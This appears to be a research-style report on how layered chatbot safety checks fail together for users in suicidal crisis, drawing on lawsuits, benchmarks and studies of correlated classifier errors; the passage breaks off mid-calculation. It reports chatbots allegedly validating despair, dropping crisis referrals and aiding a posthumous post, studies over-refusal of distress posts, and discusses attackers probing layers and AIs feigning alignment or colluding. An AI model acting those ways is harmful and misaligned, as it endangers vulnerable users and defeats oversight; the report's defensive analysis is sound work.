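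The company also did not report how many conversations it tested or who or what graded them. If the software writes no summary of a worrying conversation, the summary scores don't reflect that failure, which may be the worst outcome for the user. An average factuality score of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain trivial errors, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong.

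There are independent reasons to expect the idea to work. A summary gathers a user's scattered messages in one place, roughly as Liu and colleagues did, and chatbots responded best to that format. A model used only to detect danger may also pick up remarks that a chatbot misses while helping with a recipe.

The independent results for OpenAI's models after the update seem to conflict, but the tests differed. Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT, the consumer product, in July and August 2026 and found no loss in ordinary conversation. Their scripts ended in acute suicide risk, which the update was meant to address. Peart and colleagues tested the bare GPT-5.5 model in June and July and found a very large loss. The remarks they used never stated a crisis. Neither team tested whether ChatGPT remembers a warning sign from an earlier chat.

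### Could a shared summary become a common cause?

OpenAI mentions only ChatGPT as using the summaries, but other layers could naturally use them too. For instance, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), human reviewers already examine the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time once software has flagged an account. But if several layers rely on the same summary, an error in it can mislead them all.

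Imagine conversations that look harmless unless you know what the user wrote last week. Suppose the software writes a good summary in 80 percent of these cases. With a good summary, each of two layers misses 10 percent, independently of the other. Without one, both miss everything. The joint failure rate is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.208$$

or about 21 percent. A third layer of the same quality would bring it down only to 20.1 percent, because the missing summaries set a floor, much like the shared causes in the beta-factor model. Raising the share of good summaries from 80 to 90 percent would cut the joint failure rate to about 11 percent.

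So the summary would be a new common cause of failure, but in these conversations it would replace a worse one, because without a summary both layers would lack the same history and miss every case.

The risk is greater where a layer would have detected the danger without a summary. Suppose a summary wrongly records that the user has found a therapist and feels safe. The model, a classifier and a reviewer might all then take a worrying message less seriously than they would have without it. To prevent this, OpenAI could let summaries raise the level of caution but never lower it. It could also keep one classifier that reads only the latest message, so that an error in a summary can't stop that classifier from detecting a plain statement of intent.

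## Sympathetic framing: when friendship, fiction or philosophy hides the danger

Reading more of a conversation helps a model or classifier detect scattered warning signs, but the extra context can also mislead it, because tone and subject affect how a reader interprets the next sentence. "I'm tired of all this" is worrying from a stranger, unremarkable from a friend complaining about exams, and ordinary dialogue in a short story. A sympathetic framing is a setting, such as friendship, fiction or philosophy, that makes a dangerous exchange look caring or harmless.

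### How a frame changes what a message means

Each layer of protection can work as intended and still leave a user without help. Suppose someone has confided in a chatbot for months and now sounds hopeless. The model's training favors a warm reply, as does the system prompt if it asks for empathy. An output classifier built to find self-harm instructions finds none in a promise to stay with the user. An input classifier that reads the recent messages may also give an affectionate exchange a lower risk score than it would give the last message alone, though this is a guess.

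Philosophy and fiction hide danger differently, by supplying an innocent explanation. Suppose one user in 500 is in danger, and a certain remark about death is 50 times as common among those users as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the remark raises the odds of danger from 1:499 to 50:499, a probability of about 9 percent. In conversations about philosophy, many people who are not in danger write about death, so the same remark might be only three times as common among users in danger, which makes the probability about 0.6 percent. A classifier that triggers an alert at 5 percent would flag the remark in the first case but not in a conversation about philosophy.

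A classifier that discounts remarks about death in a chat about Seneca would be right on average, because most people who make them are writing an essay. But two excellent classifiers from different companies would both miss the one student who is in danger, because both had correctly learned what such remarks usually mean. To catch that student, a company needs evidence whose meaning doesn't depend on the philosophical framing, such as the user's age or a plain statement from the week before.

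Lawsuits describe other frames too. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* mentions a suit against Character.ai over a 14-year-old who allegedly became obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes a religious frame. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt, alleges that ChatGPT accepted his belief that he was Jesus Christ and later posed as a divine being. OpenAI did not immediately comment on his suit.

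### Alice Carrier and the chatbot as confidant

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on July 2, 2025. Her mother, Kristie, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on June 11, 2026. The details of the conversations come from Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and remain allegations.

Alice began using ChatGPT in November 2023 for help with computer problems. By March 2024 she was writing about loneliness and a breakup, and she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts. Her mother's lawyers accept that ChatGPT answered well. It suggested confiding in a trusted person, contacting a crisis line, seeking therapy and making a safety plan. They also describe its replies through the rest of 2024 as appropriate.

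The lawyers say this changed in 2025, as ChatGPT took on the role of a confidant. When Alice wrote on June 1 that she was thinking about ways to end her life, ChatGPT replied that she needed someone to sit with her and added, "Let me be that person." A month later it suggested a crisis line, and she answered that crisis lines only call the police or hang up. ChatGPT then agreed, writing that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" for people like her and that it would not press the point that night. The lawyers also quote replies that treated her hopelessness as reasonable and criticized her partner.

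Even on this account, some safeguards worked. The model brought up crisis lines more than once, gave Alice a number on the evening before she died, and at one point refused outright to help her die. It had been trained to make such referrals, but it dropped them when she objected. Her objection may well have come from bad experience. A good friend might also have stopped mentioning hotlines, but would then have looked for another person who could help. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT mostly offered to keep talking with her itself.

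The lawyers say that OpenAI's protective layers around the model never blocked or ended a conversation, sent one to a human reviewer, or alerted her family or a crisis service. They count about 41 expressions of suicidal thoughts between January 2024 and July 2025. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) gives a more cautious figure of "more than a dozen".

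The friendly frame can explain the model's replies, but it is a poor explanation for why the classifier also prompted no response. Alice said plainly, several times, that she wanted to die, and a classifier that reads one message at a time would not see the friendly context. Either it missed plain statements, which would be a serious fault unrelated to framing, or it detected them and no response followed, as allegedly happened with Adam Raine's flagged messages. The complaint contains no classifier scores, so we can't tell from it which happened. The frame may have defeated only the model, so it would be a mistake to count this case as one frame defeating every layer.

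It is also uncertain how much the frame changed the model's behavior. GPT-4o became Alice's default model in May 2024, and the lawyers concede that it still answered appropriately in January 2025, when she wrote about wanting to hurt herself. They blame updates that made GPT-4o more agreeable, including one in April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew within about a week. But by then ChatGPT also had a memory feature and a long record of what Alice had confided, so both the model and its relationship with her had changed. OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by giving her last messages to the same version of the model with and without the stored memories.

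In *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (Hamit, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available. He said OpenAI has continued to strengthen its responses in acute situations with advice from mental health experts. This answers part of the complaint. Retiring GPT-4o removes the fault if it lay in the model's agreeable manner, but the problem would remain with a new model if a classifier raised an alarm and nobody had decided what should happen next.

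Kristie Carrier wants the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when they turn to self-harm or suicide methods. This remedy has the advantage of not depending on the model's judgment of tone. But a rule broad enough to stop the replies of July 2025 might also have ended Alice's conversation in March 2024, when she asked for help and, by her mother's account, got good advice.

### Mathias Habib and the conversations about philosophy

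Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026. His parents' suit, filed in San Francisco that October, describes a different frame, philosophy. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's account that he had no history of mental health problems and had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. His first question to ChatGPT was whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful.

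The family alleges that over the next three months ChatGPT led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and presented suicide in a harmful way. At about 2:10 a.m. on March 30 he asked it directly about ending his life. His parents say nobody alerted them or the authorities in the 23 days before he died. They also allege that on his last night ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death.

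The earlier conversations would be hard to classify. LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, an Arabic report with the family's statement, says that ChatGPT told Mathias that the unexamined life is not worth living and described the idea as a sign of intellectual maturity. Teachers often repeat this saying from Socrates to teenagers, and a classifier that flagged it would also flag ordinary discussions of philosophy. Praising a 15-year-old as mature is similarly hard to classify, because a kind teacher would do the same, but it may also encourage him to keep going.

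The question on March 30 should have stood out, because on its own it is about as clear a warning as a classifier will ever get. But a model that had the whole conversation, unlike a classifier that saw only that message, could take the question as the next topic after weeks of existentialism. Alsumaria's *دعوى قضائية.. عائلة لبنانية تتهم ChatGPT بالمساهمة في وفاة ابنها* lists Albert Camus among the philosophers discussed, and Camus opened his best-known essay by calling suicide the one truly serious philosophical problem.

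If the allegation is accurate, the request to schedule a post would, by contrast, have looked harmless to a classifier that read it alone. Only someone who knew about March 30 would have had reason to worry. So in this one case the company needed one detector that ignored the context and another that kept track of it. OpenAI announced its safety summaries three weeks after Mathias died.

By the family's account, several layers stayed silent:

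- The model continued the philosophical discussion and allegedly encouraged harmful ideas.
- No system restricted Mathias's use or blocked the conversation, although the family says that ChatGPT had his age on record.
- Nobody alerted his parents, although OpenAI had introduced parental alerts the year before.

LBCI doesn't report whether the Habibs had linked their accounts, which the alerts require. Policy may also explain why OpenAI didn't alert the authorities, since in August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. The model's alleged behavior is harder to explain. By November 2025, as Thubron reports, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it had since relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics. If that rule was still in force in March and the family's account is right, either the system didn't apply its record of Mathias's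 age or the philosophical framing kept the rule from taking effect. A copy of the conversation that showed the age setting would greatly help determine which happened.

The Habib and Carrier cases also involve different models. In a press release, Tech Justice Law (2026) says it expects the Habib suit to join the coordinated California cases, which it describes as concerning GPT-4o. But Reuters reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so Mathias's question on March 30 must have gone to a newer model. OpenAI may therefore be unable to give the answer it gave Kristie Carrier, that the version in question no longer exists. OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the Habib suit.

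The family's case depends heavily on who steered the conversation. Their lawyers say that ChatGPT led Mathias into these subjects "unprompted". Yet he had chosen on his own to read Marcus Aurelius, and a curious reader can get from the Stoics to Nietzsche without help. According to Alsumaria, his father believes that ChatGPT widened the discussion by raising new questions and suggesting further ideas. Anyone with the chat logs could test this by checking who first mentioned each philosopher. Even if Mathias always did so, the company would still have to explain what happened after March 30.

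### What changes when the words stay the same

A direct test of sympathetic framing would put the same statement of danger into a friendly chat, a story and a philosophy discussion, then record what the model and a separate classifier did with each version. Published research has only partly done this. *For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!* (2025) tested a related problem by first making a high-risk intention plain and then giving the models a more harmless reason for the request. The design is useful because the danger is already in the conversation, so a model that complies has let a later explanation override an earlier warning. But the researchers were imitating a determined user, so the results are a poor guide to how often safeguards weaken for someone who is simply confiding.

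Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, kept users' words fixed and varied the information given with them. They gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and 1,743 posts about self-harm from two other collections. Each model received every post in four versions: alone, with labels identifying suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol written with clinicians, and with both. The labels are the reverse of a sympathetic frame because they tell the model outright what kind of message it is reading.

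The labels made models more willing to engage, but did not reliably make their replies safer and sometimes made them riskier. The clinicians' protocol consistently lowered both risk and refusals. If a company uses a classifier to warn a model about a misleading frame, the warning may therefore need to include instructions on what to do next, as the guidance in Sword Health's system does.

When the models received the Reddit posts alone, without a frame, between 17.8 and 63.9 percent of their replies had at least one fault, depending on the model. The most common kind was inattention to what the person had disclosed. These percentages may be too high, because an AI judge checked each reply against 29 possible faults. If it wrongly reported each fault just 1 percent of the time, independently, it would find fault with about a quarter of flawless replies. The differences between the four versions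 are more reliable, because the same judge scored them all without being told which version it was scoring.

Depending on the collection, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21 to 28 percent of the posts, Llama-3.1-8B 10 to 19 percent, and GPT-4o-mini 3 to 7 percent. The other five models rarely did. The people who wrote the posts were mostly expressing distress and not asking for anything harmful, so a refusal can leave them worse off.

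To find out why models refuse such posts, Goel and colleagues looked inside six of them. As a model reads a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over ordinary harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{d} = \text{average state (harmful)} - \text{average state (harmless)}$$

The result, $\mathbf{d}$, is a direction in which the model's internal state tends to move when it is about to refuse. The researchers left suicide and self-harm out of the instructions, but the direction still helped predict which suicidal posts a model would refuse. When they removed it from the internal states of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the models refused less often, but their replies became riskier in several cases.

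If refusal does respond mainly to how much a message resembles a harmful request, a model could wrongly refuse a desperate plea and miss a calm question about whether life is worth living. Trained refusal would then be a weak protection in conversations like those that Mathias Habib's family describes, which apparently contained nothing to refuse for most of three months. This is an inference from Goel and colleagues' results, since they tested single posts rather than conversations.

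No published study seems to have tested whether the same changes of frame weaken separate classifiers. The audit of the chatbot Ash compared a model with a classifier but did not vary the frame. A company could test this cheaply by putting a few hundred plain statements of danger in several frames each and recording both scores.

### Someone who searches for gaps

The discussion so far assumes that users reach a weak spot by accident, but some security specialists would object that a determined person looks for one. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent adversary can test every layer and aim for the weakest point of each, so one very strong layer may be worth more than many mediocre ones. On this view, it hardly matters whether the layers' failures are naturally correlated, because the adversary will make them coincide.

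A little arithmetic shows how far this is true. If a harmful request gets past every layer with probability $q$, and each new attempt is a fresh draw, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If three layers each miss 10 percent of attempts and fail independently, $q$ is 0.1 percent. Suppose correlation raises it to 5 percent, about the figure in the earlier three-layer example.

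| Attempts | Chance of success, independent layers | Chance of success, correlated layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 30 | 3% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

Someone willing to try a thousand times will probably succeed either way, which is the part of the objection that holds. For someone who tries once or three times, correlation makes roughly a fiftyfold difference. (Real attempts by one person resemble each other, so the exact figures mean little.)

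The objection is stronger if the searcher can tell which layer blocked an attempt. They could then work on the layers one at a time, at about ten attempts each, and get through in around 30 attempts instead of 1,000. A company can make this harder by not revealing which layer acted. A layer that sends an alert without changing the reply also helps, because it gives the user no feedback to learn from. OscarD accepts that even weak layers can delay an attacker and give warning, and that less correlated layers remain useful.

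The adversaries in OscarD's essay are hostile states and superhuman AI systems, which people in crisis seldom resemble. Alice Carrier asked how to cope with suicidal thoughts long before she asked about anything dangerous, and Mathias Habib's first question about Stoicism was whether it could hurt him. If their families are right, neither needed to search for a gap in the safeguards, because the conversation moved toward one. OpenAI called Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT "misuse", but someone can break the terms of use without attacking a safeguard, and even while hoping that it works.

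Some people in crisis reword a request after a refusal, and a few are persistent. They fall in the upper rows of the table, where making the layers less alike helps most. Rewording is also a warning sign. If a user has plainly said that they are in danger, a new explanation for the same request, such as a story, a course or curiosity, should not lower the level of caution, however reasonable it sounds. A company could enforce this with a rule that keeps the earlier warning active for the rest of the conversation.

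The single very strong layer that OscarD recommends would be hard to design here. A refusal that nobody could get around would be worth having, because it would keep dangerous information from everyone. But much of the harm that Kristie Carrier alleges came from replies that contained no such information and told her daughter that hotlines were no use and that the chatbot would stay with her.

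## Language models that make the same mistakes: shared data, ancestry and policy

A chatbot's maker can add a classifier to check messages and replies in case a friendly or philosophical conversation misleads the chatbot. Many classifiers are now language models themselves, with some extra training or just a prompt to look for danger. Such a classifier is a separate safeguard layer only to the extent that it misses different conversations than the chatbot does, even if it runs on its own servers and comes from a different company. There are reasons to expect that it will miss many of the same ones.

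### Three routes to a shared blind spot

Two models can learn the same mistake from the same text. Developers pretrain a model on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the public web, before they teach it to chat or classify. If teenagers start using a new phrase for wanting to die, and the phrase hardly appears in that writing, a chatbot and a classifier from rival companies may both treat it as a joke.

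Ancestry is a closer link. A company can turn a chatbot into a classifier by training it further on examples, or have it label thousands of messages and train a smaller model on the labels. In the second case, the classifier learns the chatbot's mistakes as if they were correct answers, though it may not learn all of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), a different team from that of *Risk and Refusal*, trained larger models on labels from smaller ones in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They looked at questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model still answered 72 percent of these correctly.

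A model's ancestry isn't always public. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two.

The third route is a written policy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a common training method in which one model scores another's replies against a "constitution", a set of rules written by people. If a company uses the same rules to decide what its chatbot refuses and what its classifier flags, any gap in the rules becomes a gap in both. Adam Raine's family alleges such a shared cause at OpenAI. Buying the classifier from another vendor doesn't help if the vendor receives the same rules. This is probably the easiest route to close,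 because a clinician can read a policy and notice what is missing, while nobody can read all of a model's pretraining text.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions).

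Helm questions have three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. On average, they did so 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

On Hugging Face, models agreed more on their errors if they shared a base architecture (by 7.6 percentage points) or a developer (6.6 points). On Helm, sharing a developer mattered less (2.2 points) and accuracy mattered more. According to the researchers' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. A company that adds another vendor's best model as a second layer may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

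This measure doesn't suit safeguards very well, however. A classifier that can only answer "safe" or "dangerous" has just one way to be wrong, so any two classifiers that are both wrong have given the same answer. What matters for them is how often both are wrong at all. The measure that Goel and colleagues devised, called CAPA, can handle this. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

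$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected agreement. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of messages, because both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent. If two classifiers with the same accuracy agree on 91 percent, CAPA is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 percent of messages instead of 1 percent. For multiple-choice questions, CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

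Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models with extra training to follow instructions, the kind companies use in chatbots.

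Better models also make fewer mistakes, and this can outweigh the overlap. If two classifiers miss the same 5 percent of dangerous messages, 5 percent get past both, compared with 9 percent for two classifiers that each miss 30 percent independently.

Similarity may be more of a problem for classifiers that check a chatbot's replies. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The reason Kim and colleagues give is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. An output classifier that closely resembles the chatbot could approve a bad reply for the same reason.

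### Nine judges, about two votes

The models in these two studies are fairly old, but work from 2026 points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of them. To express the overlap in errors, he used a formula from survey statistics:

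$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent judges. More judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. Some of these may be sentences on which reasonable people disagree, so the judges' answers may not be clear errors.

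But a chatbot's safeguards can be set up so that one alarm is enough, without a majority vote. On average, a single judge was wrong on about 32 percent of the items. If one correct answer out of nine had been enough, the panel would have failed on only 5.1 percent. That is about a sixth of the average judge's failure rate, though far higher than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. Relying on a single alarm also produces more false alarms.

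*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten openly available judges is equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore seems to reduce the correlation, but much of it remains.

### From exam questions to people in crisis

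A conversation with someone in crisis has no fixed set of correct answers, and the right reply may depend on something the user wrote an hour earlier. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues caution that multiple-choice results are weak evidence about open-ended replies. Sharing gaps in chemistry knowledge is also different from sharing a tendency to miss despair. Companies deliberately train their chatbots to respond to distress, and their training differs. In the test by Peart and colleagues, which presented warning signs one at a time, Claude Opus 5 usually met the support workers' standard and GPT-5.5 almost never did, so those two models don't share all their failures.

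*InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for people caring for a relative, is more relevant to the question. It compares how often models from four vendors detected direct statements of crisis and masked ones, such as "don't know how much longer".

| Model | Direct statements noticed | Masked signals noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 42.5% | 12.0% |
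| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18.2% | 5.3% |

All four did much worse on masked signals, which is the condition for correlated failure in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The scores are provisional, come from only 17 scenarios judged by a language model, and don't show whether the models missed the same ones. But even if the models failed independently, about 54 percent of masked signals would be missed by all four, based on the product of their miss rates, so here the weakness of each layer matters more than the correlation between them.

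### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai listed seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend and seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail. They then judged, without any test data, which conditions threaten each technique.

Two of the techniques train a model on ratings from people or from another model. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems. "Yes" in the table means the technique is vulnerable.

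| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities jump or become extreme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| AI only pretends to share human goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
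| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow bad training spreads to other behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behavior in training fails to carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three cheapest techniques, in the first three columns, share five of the seven weaknesses, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share a sixth. Dung and Mai attribute this to all three techniques' reliance on the standard process of pretraining and fine-tuning. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since they clearly share only the last weakness. The details are inconsistent in places. For example, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but neither weakness is marked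 for it in their table.

They call the analysis exploratory. It concerns catastrophes caused by very capable AI systems and doesn't measure chatbot products. A shared "yes" doesn't mean that two techniques would fail in the same conversation. Collusion between AI systems has little to do with crisis support, but the last row does apply, because a refusal learned in short exchanges may not carry over to a long, affectionate one. A company that trained both its chatbot and its classifier on short examples would have that weakness in both layers.

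### Combinations that researchers have tested

The obvious ways to make layers differ are to buy them from different vendors, add simple keyword rules, train a classifier on clinical data, or read the model's internal activity instead of its words. Researchers have tested some of these methods, but seldom on crisis conversations.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of vendors and word rules. It studies checks on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The checks are meant to block harmful actions, such as deleting a company's database. Yang ran 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, and several language-model judges on the same 560 actions that should be blocked.

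Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 59 actions, or 10.5 percent. If they had failed independently, they would have missed 1.1 percent together, but they missed 5.2 percent. The rules missed more actions than either judge, 13.4 percent, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3 percent, about what independence predicts. (These figures count an action as caught if the check referred it to a person. Counting referrals as misses changed several of Yang's other conclusions, but not this contrast.)

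Changing vendors made little difference. The misses of a judge from DeepSeek, another AI company, overlapped nearly as much with the Claude judges' misses as those did with each other. Yang reports no advantage from mixing vendors where there were reliable records of which model answered.

Yang also added a set of rules for cloud computing. By the stricter count, this cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But the added rules caught nothing that had got past three judges, because those judges were already catching the same cases, much as in the earlier three-layer example.

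The rules also have a serious weakness. They missed 53 percent of a set of actions outside the areas they covered. Yang doesn't claim to have proved that the rules and that judge fail independently, because they missed only seven actions in common, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

A word list is attractive for a chatbot because it flags "I want to die" even when the conversation is warm in tone or about Seneca. But people can express despair in far more ways than they can write a command to delete a database. *InvisibleBench* concludes from its results that products need fixed rules for routing crises. Such rules could well help with the direct statements that the four models it tested often missed, but a word list is likely to be weakest at detecting masked signals.

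Clinical data look more promising for catching messages that general filters miss. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports the health company Verily's test of its own crisis filter on 1,800 messages. The filter caught 94 percent of the messages about self-harm, while two general safety filters caught 70 and 84 percent. Of about 131 self-harm messages, Verily's filter missed 8 and the weaker general filter missed 39. The study doesn't report which messages the filters missed together, but even if all 8 were among the 39, Verily's filter caught at least 31 of the messages the other missed. Verily had the advantage of testing its own filter on its own dataset, and single messages are easier to classify than conversations.

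Stamatis and colleagues audited the chatbot Ash in real use and found that it responded to nearly all the confirmed cases its classifier missed. The classifier was trained on real users' conversations rather than examples that developers made up.

| First layer | Second layer | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also missed |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Another judge, same vendor | 49% (29 of 59) |
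| Language-model judge | Fixed rules | 12% (7 of 59) |
| General safety filter | Verily's clinical filter | At most 21% (8 of 39) |
| Ash's classifier | Ash's chatbot | 4% (3 of 80) |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the combinations. Only the last row involves real conversations with people who might be in danger.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity can miss nearly all prompts designed to get past safeguards, even though they seem like the most independent kind because rewording a request might not hide signs of harm in that activity. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested two of these detectors among seven safeguards around a small model from 2023. On ordinary requests, one detector separated harmful from harmless quite well. But on 800 prompts that an automated search had designed to get past safeguards, that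 detector blocked only 30 and the other blocked none, while a separate classifier blocked 786. The full set of seven also refused 83 percent of a sample of harmless requests, which would make a chatbot nearly useless. People in crisis don't write like the prompts from the automated search, so these detectors might do better with them, but nobody seems to have published that test.

The studies differ on how much case difficulty explains why safeguards fail together. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, it explained 71 percent of the correlation between safeguards, excluding the strong classifier. For Yang's judges, it explained 32 to 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. In Kohli's main test, it explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall, or 14 percent with a finer scale.

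The researchers probably disagree partly because they defined a hard case differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often the model failed without any safeguards, Yang by how many other checks failed, and Kohli by how much people disagreed about the answer. Cases that are hard for language models may therefore not be especially hard for people, and test writers who choose conversations that seem hard to them could leave out the ones that every model misses.

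Classifiers do differ usefully in how they handle very long texts. Of the 15 that *LongGuard* (2026) compares, some break down almost completely, some stop giving a readable verdict, some overlook danger in the middle of the text, and two hold up well. A company choosing a second classifier for long conversations could learn more from a comparison like this than from the vendors' names.

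## Human review, parental alerts and trusted contacts: do they depend on the same detectors?

OpenAI now involves parents, friends and trained reviewers in ChatGPT's safeguards, but they normally hear about a conversation only after software has flagged it. They ought to make a good second layer for conversations that language models tend to misjudge, because they did not learn from the same web pages as the chatbot.

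### From a flag to a message on someone's phone

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that parents would soon get notifications "when the system detects their teen is in a moment of acute distress". By the launch later that month, OpenAI had added human reviewers. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, explained that software flags an exchange for review by specially trained staff, who may then notify the parents.

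The same sequence still applies, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* as of late November 2026. The alerts now also cover signs of disordered eating and the permanent closure of an account over violence. Parents learn the kind of concern but can't read the conversation. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

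Adults got their own version in May 2026, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. Suppose a woman has named her sister as her trusted contact, and the sister has accepted. If the woman writes something that the software flags as a serious sign of self-harm, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister and suggests ways she could start the conversation herself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the sister gets a short message asking her to check in.

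OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* is unusually clear that human review and alerts to contacts depend on detection. If the user never sees the warning that ChatGPT may notify someone, no reviewer will receive the conversation and the contact will not get an alert.

| | Parental alert | Trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's | Adults with a personal account whose chosen contact accepted within a week |
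| What prompts it | Serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or account closure over violence | Serious concern about suicide |
| Who decides | Trained reviewers, though alerts about violence may follow another process | Trained reviewers |
| Who can end it | Either person, but the parent hears if the teenager unlinks | Either person |

Neither feature protects people who haven't set it up, including adults who have nobody to name and whose isolation may be part of what puts them at risk. Parental alerts stop when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18, and the user then has to set up a trusted contact separately.

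OpenAI doesn't say whether the same program triggers both parental and trusted-contact alerts. It says its general monitoring uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools, so a conversation that one tool misses may still reach a reviewer through another. But the reviewers and the software apply the same company policies, so any gaps in those policies affect both.

### What a reviewer can and can't add

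Suppose the software misses 20 percent of dangerous conversations, and a reviewer misjudges 10 percent of the dangerous conversations they read. If the reviewer read everything, and the two sets of mistakes were independent, only 2 percent would get past both:

$$0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

But the reviewer reads only what the software has flagged, and no alert goes out unless the reviewer agrees. The share of dangerous conversations that lead to no alert is therefore

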